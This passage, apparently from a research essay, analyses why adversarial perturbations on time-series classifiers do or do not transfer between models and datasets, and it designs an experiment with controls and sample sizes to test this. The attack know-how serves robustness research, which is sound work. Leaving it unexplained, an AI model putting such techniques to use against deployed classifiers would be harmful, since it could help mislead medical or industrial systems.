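| 0.3 | −0.12 |

The predicted label changes only if the score crosses the decision boundary. If a series starts 0.2 below the boundary, the attack succeeds only when the agreement q is above 0.83. An attack that works at q = 1 can therefore fail if q drops by a sixth.

Two unrelated models rarely agree at exactly half of the readings. If agreement at each of the 150 readings were a separate coin toss, the score would typically move up or down by about 0.024, which is 8% of the full effect. Random noise of +0.1 or −0.1 at each reading would move the score by about as much. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the expected effect of such noise is zero.

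Chance has a larger effect when neighbouring weights tend to have the same sign. If the signs of the two models' weights match or differ in blocks of 15 readings, there are only ten independent outcomes, and the typical change rises to 0.095, about a third of the full effect. This change is as likely to help the victim as the attacker.

### Timing and sampling rate

Many signals repeat, and two models can respond to the same repeating pattern at different moments. Suppose w alternates between ten positive and ten negative weights, so one cycle lasts 20 readings, and u has the same pattern with a delay. With a delay of two readings, 80% of the signs agree and the score moves by 0.18 instead of 0.30. A delay of five readings, a quarter of a cycle, cancels the effect. With a delay of ten, half a cycle, the score moves by −0.30, so the attack makes the victim more confident in the correct label.

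If u follows a sine wave with a cycle of P readings, the effect at a delay of d readings is proportional to cos(2πd/P), so it is also zero when the delay is a quarter of a cycle and fully reversed when it is half a cycle.

A difference in sampling rate stretches the pattern instead of delaying it. A pattern that spans 20 readings at 50 readings a second spans 40 at 100 readings a second. If an attacker replays the old perturbation reading by reading, its signs match those needed at the new rate for about 47% of the 150 readings, so it has almost no effect.

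An attack generator handles delays better than a fixed perturbation because it can place its changes relative to a peak or dip in the series. This helps only if both victim models rely on that peak or dip in the same way.

### Why gradients align

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, extend the argument to nonlinear models by replacing the weights with gradients. If ĝ is the gradient of the surrogate's error, g is the gradient of the victim's, and the budget ε limits the perturbation's straight-line length, then

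rise in the victim's error ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos(ĝ, g)

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine equals 2q − 1 if all the weights in two linear models have the same size. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for linear classifiers, where it is exact.

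According to the formula, an attack might succeed because the gradients align or because the victim is sensitive to small changes (‖g‖ is large). A badly aligned perturbation (cosine 0.2) does as much damage to a victim with a gradient of length 5 as a perfectly aligned one does to a victim with a gradient of length 1. A high success rate on a new dataset may therefore reflect a fragile victim rather than much shared structure.

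Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the surrogate's error changes when the attacker retrains it on a different sample. If the error changes a lot, the perturbation probably fits quirks of one training run. Their experiments covered handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. In the digit experiments, they trained the surrogate and the victim on separate sets of 5,900 images from the same collection, so these results concern cross-model transfer.

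Goodfellow and colleagues offer one of several explanations for why models trained on the same data have similar gradients. They suggest that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same training set. They gave adversarial digits made on a deep network to a simple linear classifier. When both were wrong, the two models chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The deep network and a radial basis function network, which is much less linear, did so 54.3% of the time.

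*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes transfer to "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can destroy. Because these patterns belong to the data, models trained on separate samples from one source tend to learn the same ones. In the paper's experiments, architectures that learned more from images in which only non-robust features were useful were also fooled more often by transferred attacks.

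A third explanation is that attacks transfer when networks store features in similar arrangements. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, study networks that represent more features than they have internal dimensions. The features must overlap, so changing one also disturbs others, which an attacker can exploit. They trained small networks on artificial data from different random starting weights. Attacks transferred between these networks 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, 33% when they were correlated in pairs and 98% when one cyclic pattern of correlation linked all the classes. Stronger correlations left fewer ways to arrange the features, so the networks arranged them similarly.

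Readings in a time series are usually correlated with their neighbours, which may help attacks transfer between models of the same dataset. But each dataset has its own correlations. If this explanation is right, there is little reason to expect a network trained on engine noise to arrange its features like one trained on heartbeats. Stevinson and colleagues did not test transfer between networks trained on data with different correlations.

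Models trained on the same dataset aren't necessarily aligned either. Hsu and colleagues studied sets of models that are almost equally accurate on the same data. In their experiments with small decision trees, attacks designed against the best tree did less damage to trees whose predictions differed more from that tree's. They suggest that a defender could respond to an attack by switching to another model in the set.

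An attacker might make transfer more likely by using a surrogate trained to resist attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that image classifiers trained this way produced perturbations that transferred better. To recognise an ostrich, such a classifier relied on the head, body and legs, whereas an ordinary one relied more on fine texture. The closest parallel in time series may be Jia and Liao's perturbation, which imitates a recognised sign of a heart attack.

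### Where the explanation falls short

The cosine describes the gradient at the original input, but the attack moves the input away from there. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The linear formula may therefore be a poor approximation even over the distance of an ordinary attack.

Comparing gradients over the whole input can also mislead. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) notes that the cosine counts every pixel, including many that a robust model effectively ignores. The same problem arises with a time-series model that relies mainly on one spike, because the cosine also counts agreement over the flat parts of the trace, which matters little.

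*FlyHack* (2026) reports transfer without alignment. The study compared 50 networks based on the wiring of a fly's visual system with six ordinary convolutional networks. Between convolutional networks of the same size, the average cosine was slightly negative (−0.08), yet attacks with a fixed budget transferred half of the time. This figure comes from only 24 outcomes. With a fixed budget, attacks transferred more often between the fly networks (61%) than between the convolutional ones (50%), but when the budget depended on the source model, they transferred less often between the fly networks (15%) than between the convolutional ones (29%).

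Sah and Ghasemzadeh propose that their wearable-sensor results arise because models trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. To check this, they measured how accurately each target model classified clean series from the source dataset and compared that accuracy with the success of targeted attacks. They describe the two as "directly proportional". Across datasets, both were low, as expected if their explanation is right.

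In their other results, accuracy on foreign data matched attack success less closely. Targeted attacks mostly failed between groups of people in MHEALTH, where this accuracy was high, and sometimes succeeded from wrist to chest, where it was low, although the target labels also differed. Low accuracy is probably a useful warning that two models have little in common, but accuracy doesn't predict the success rate.

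### Length, scale and class numbers

An attacker who reuses a perturbation on a longer series has to decide what to do with the extra readings. A 150-reading perturbation applied once to a 500-reading series can achieve at most 30% of the effect of a full-length one, assuming weights of equal size. Repeating it end to end covers the whole series, but helps only if the victim model responds to the same pattern each time. Stretching it to full length turns a cycle of 20 readings into one of about 67. A convolutional generator that accepts any length, like that of Jiang and colleagues, avoids this choice.

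Normalisation can remove part of an attack. Many classifiers subtract the mean of each incoming series, which also subtracts the mean of the perturbation. If the perturbation raises 70% of the readings by ε and lowers the rest by ε, its mean is 0.4ε. After normalisation, the raised readings are only 0.6ε higher and the others are 1.4ε lower. A perturbation that raises every reading by the same amount disappears. An attacker whose surrogate doesn't normalise its inputs could easily rely on such a uniform shift.

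The attacker also has to convert the perturbation budget into the new dataset's units. If the budget is 0.1 standard deviations, the attacker needs at least a few series from the target to estimate its standard deviation, or a good guess.

Finally, the class numbers in different UCR datasets have no common meaning. UC Riverside's example code reads each series' class as a number from the first column of the file. Class 1 could be a healthy heartbeat in one dataset and a faulty engine in another. If two related datasets number the same two classes in opposite orders, a targeted attack that should move the score towards the intended class moves it away by the same amount. The attacker can fix this by renumbering the classes, but must first know what each number means in both datasets.

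### Could a generator learn a rule that works anywhere?

The case for reuse is strongest for generators that receive a gradient as well as the series, as the GATN of Karim and colleagues does. The gradient already shows which readings affect the particular victim model, so the generator doesn't have to learn this and could instead learn a general rule for turning gradients into perturbations.

FGSM is one such rule, and it works for heartbeats, engines and power use alike. A generator could easily learn something close to it, and might even learn a better rule, such as one that makes smaller changes where the series is smooth. Its weights would then contain little that is specific to one dataset, so an attacker could reuse them against a new victim model. If differences in gradient size cause trouble, the attacker could rescale each gradient before passing it to the generator.

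This argument holds for the generator. But a black-box attacker still has to train a new student to supply the gradients, which is the part of the attack that needs data from the target. With white-box access, the attacker needs no student, but can also run FGSM without training anything.

Public pretrained forecasters are a partial exception because the attacker can compute their gradients directly. Against these models, a reused generator is worthwhile only if it outperforms a simple gradient attack or needs less compute.

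Four versions of the attack would separate the contribution of the generator from that of the student:

| Generator trained on | Gradients from a student trained on | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| the old dataset | the old dataset | an attack with no retraining |
| the old dataset | the new dataset | reuse of the generator alone |
| the new dataset | the new dataset | a fully retrained attack |
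| nothing (FGSM) | the new dataset | the student's contribution without a generator |

If the second version did no better than the fourth at the same budget, the old generator would add nothing. The first version is possible only if the old student accepts series of the new length and the classes correspond. Karim and colleagues tested only the third version.

### A source-by-target test

A decisive test would be to train a generator and a victim on each of several datasets, then run every generator against every victim. The results form a table with one row per source dataset and one column per target dataset. In every cell, the generator alters held-out series from the target dataset, whereas the wearable-sensor study used series from the source dataset. The diagonal cells measure success within a dataset, and the other cells measure transfer between datasets.

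Six UCR datasets would make a good start: FordA and FordB, FreezerRegularTrain and FreezerSmallTrain, and the two fetal ECG datasets. They give six cells on the diagonal, six between related datasets and 24 between unrelated ones. The generators should accept series of any length, and their attacks should be untargeted because the fetal ECG datasets have 42 classes and the Ford datasets only two. Gradient-free generators such as GENADA would test the claim most directly. For GATN, each cell would need the four versions described above. Karim and colleagues state that their models' weights are public, and their 42 datasets include the Ford and fetal ECG pairs, so some of this work may need no new training.

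Researchers should first check the related pairs for shared series. The names of the two Freezer datasets suggest that their training sets are a larger and a smaller sample from one collection. If their test files are the same, an attack from one to the other measures cross-model transfer. The two fetal ECG datasets could contain the same heartbeats recorded from two positions, in which case both recordings of a heartbeat should stay on the same side of the training split. To find duplicates, one can compute the distance from each series to its closest match in the other dataset and look for values near zero. Comparing the series at different time offsets would also reveal windows that overlap in time.

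The attack success rate should count only series that the victim first classified correctly. Each column also needs some controls:

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The victim's error on unaltered series | mistakes that the victim makes anyway |
| Random noise of +ε or −ε at each reading | disruption that any change of this size would cause |
| An untrained generator with random weights | lucky effects of smooth patterns, which independent noise lacks |
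| A generator trained on the target dataset | a victim that is hard for any generator to fool |

In an invented example, the FordA generator fools the FordB victim on 20% of series, noise fools it on 6%, and a generator trained on FordB fools it on 62%. The transferred attack's gain over noise is then (20 − 6) / (62 − 6), or 25%, of the retrained attack's gain. This ratio is more informative than the 20% alone, and it makes columns with fragile and robust victims easier to compare.

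The researcher should fix the budget, the architecture and the stopping point using only the source data, because choosing them by their success on the target would be a mild form of retraining. Changing the budget can reverse a ranking, as it did in *FlyHack*, so reporting results for at least two budgets, such as 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations, would be sensible. Measuring the cosine similarity between the source and target victims' gradients on the same series, where both models accept it, would show whether gradient alignment predicts the cells in which transfer succeeds.

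### How many series does the test need?

Transfer may be weak, so the test should be able to tell a success rate of 10% from the 5% that noise might achieve. With separate series for the two conditions, the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.05 · 0.95 + 0.10 · 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Each condition therefore needs about 430 series that the victim classifies correctly, or about 480 test series if the victim is 90% accurate.

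Giving the same series to both the generator and the noise control is more efficient. The comparison then depends on the series where only one of the two succeeds. If the generator fools the victim on every series where noise does, about 155 correctly classified series are enough. If successes under the two conditions are unrelated, about 440 are needed, so planning for 440 is safer.

Many UCR datasets, including ECG200, are too small to use as targets, because a near-zero result on them would be weak evidence. They can still serve as sources.

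Testing more series can't make up for training too few models, because all the series in one cell pass through the same generator and victim, and a different random start could change the result. In the experiment by Stevinson and colleagues with paired inputs, the transfer rate was 33% with a spread of 18 points. Each cell should therefore use several generators and victims, perhaps five of each, and the results should include the variation between them. The analysis must also allow for the number of cells. With 30 cross-dataset cells and a 5% significance level, one or two would probably appear to differ from noise even if no attack transferred.
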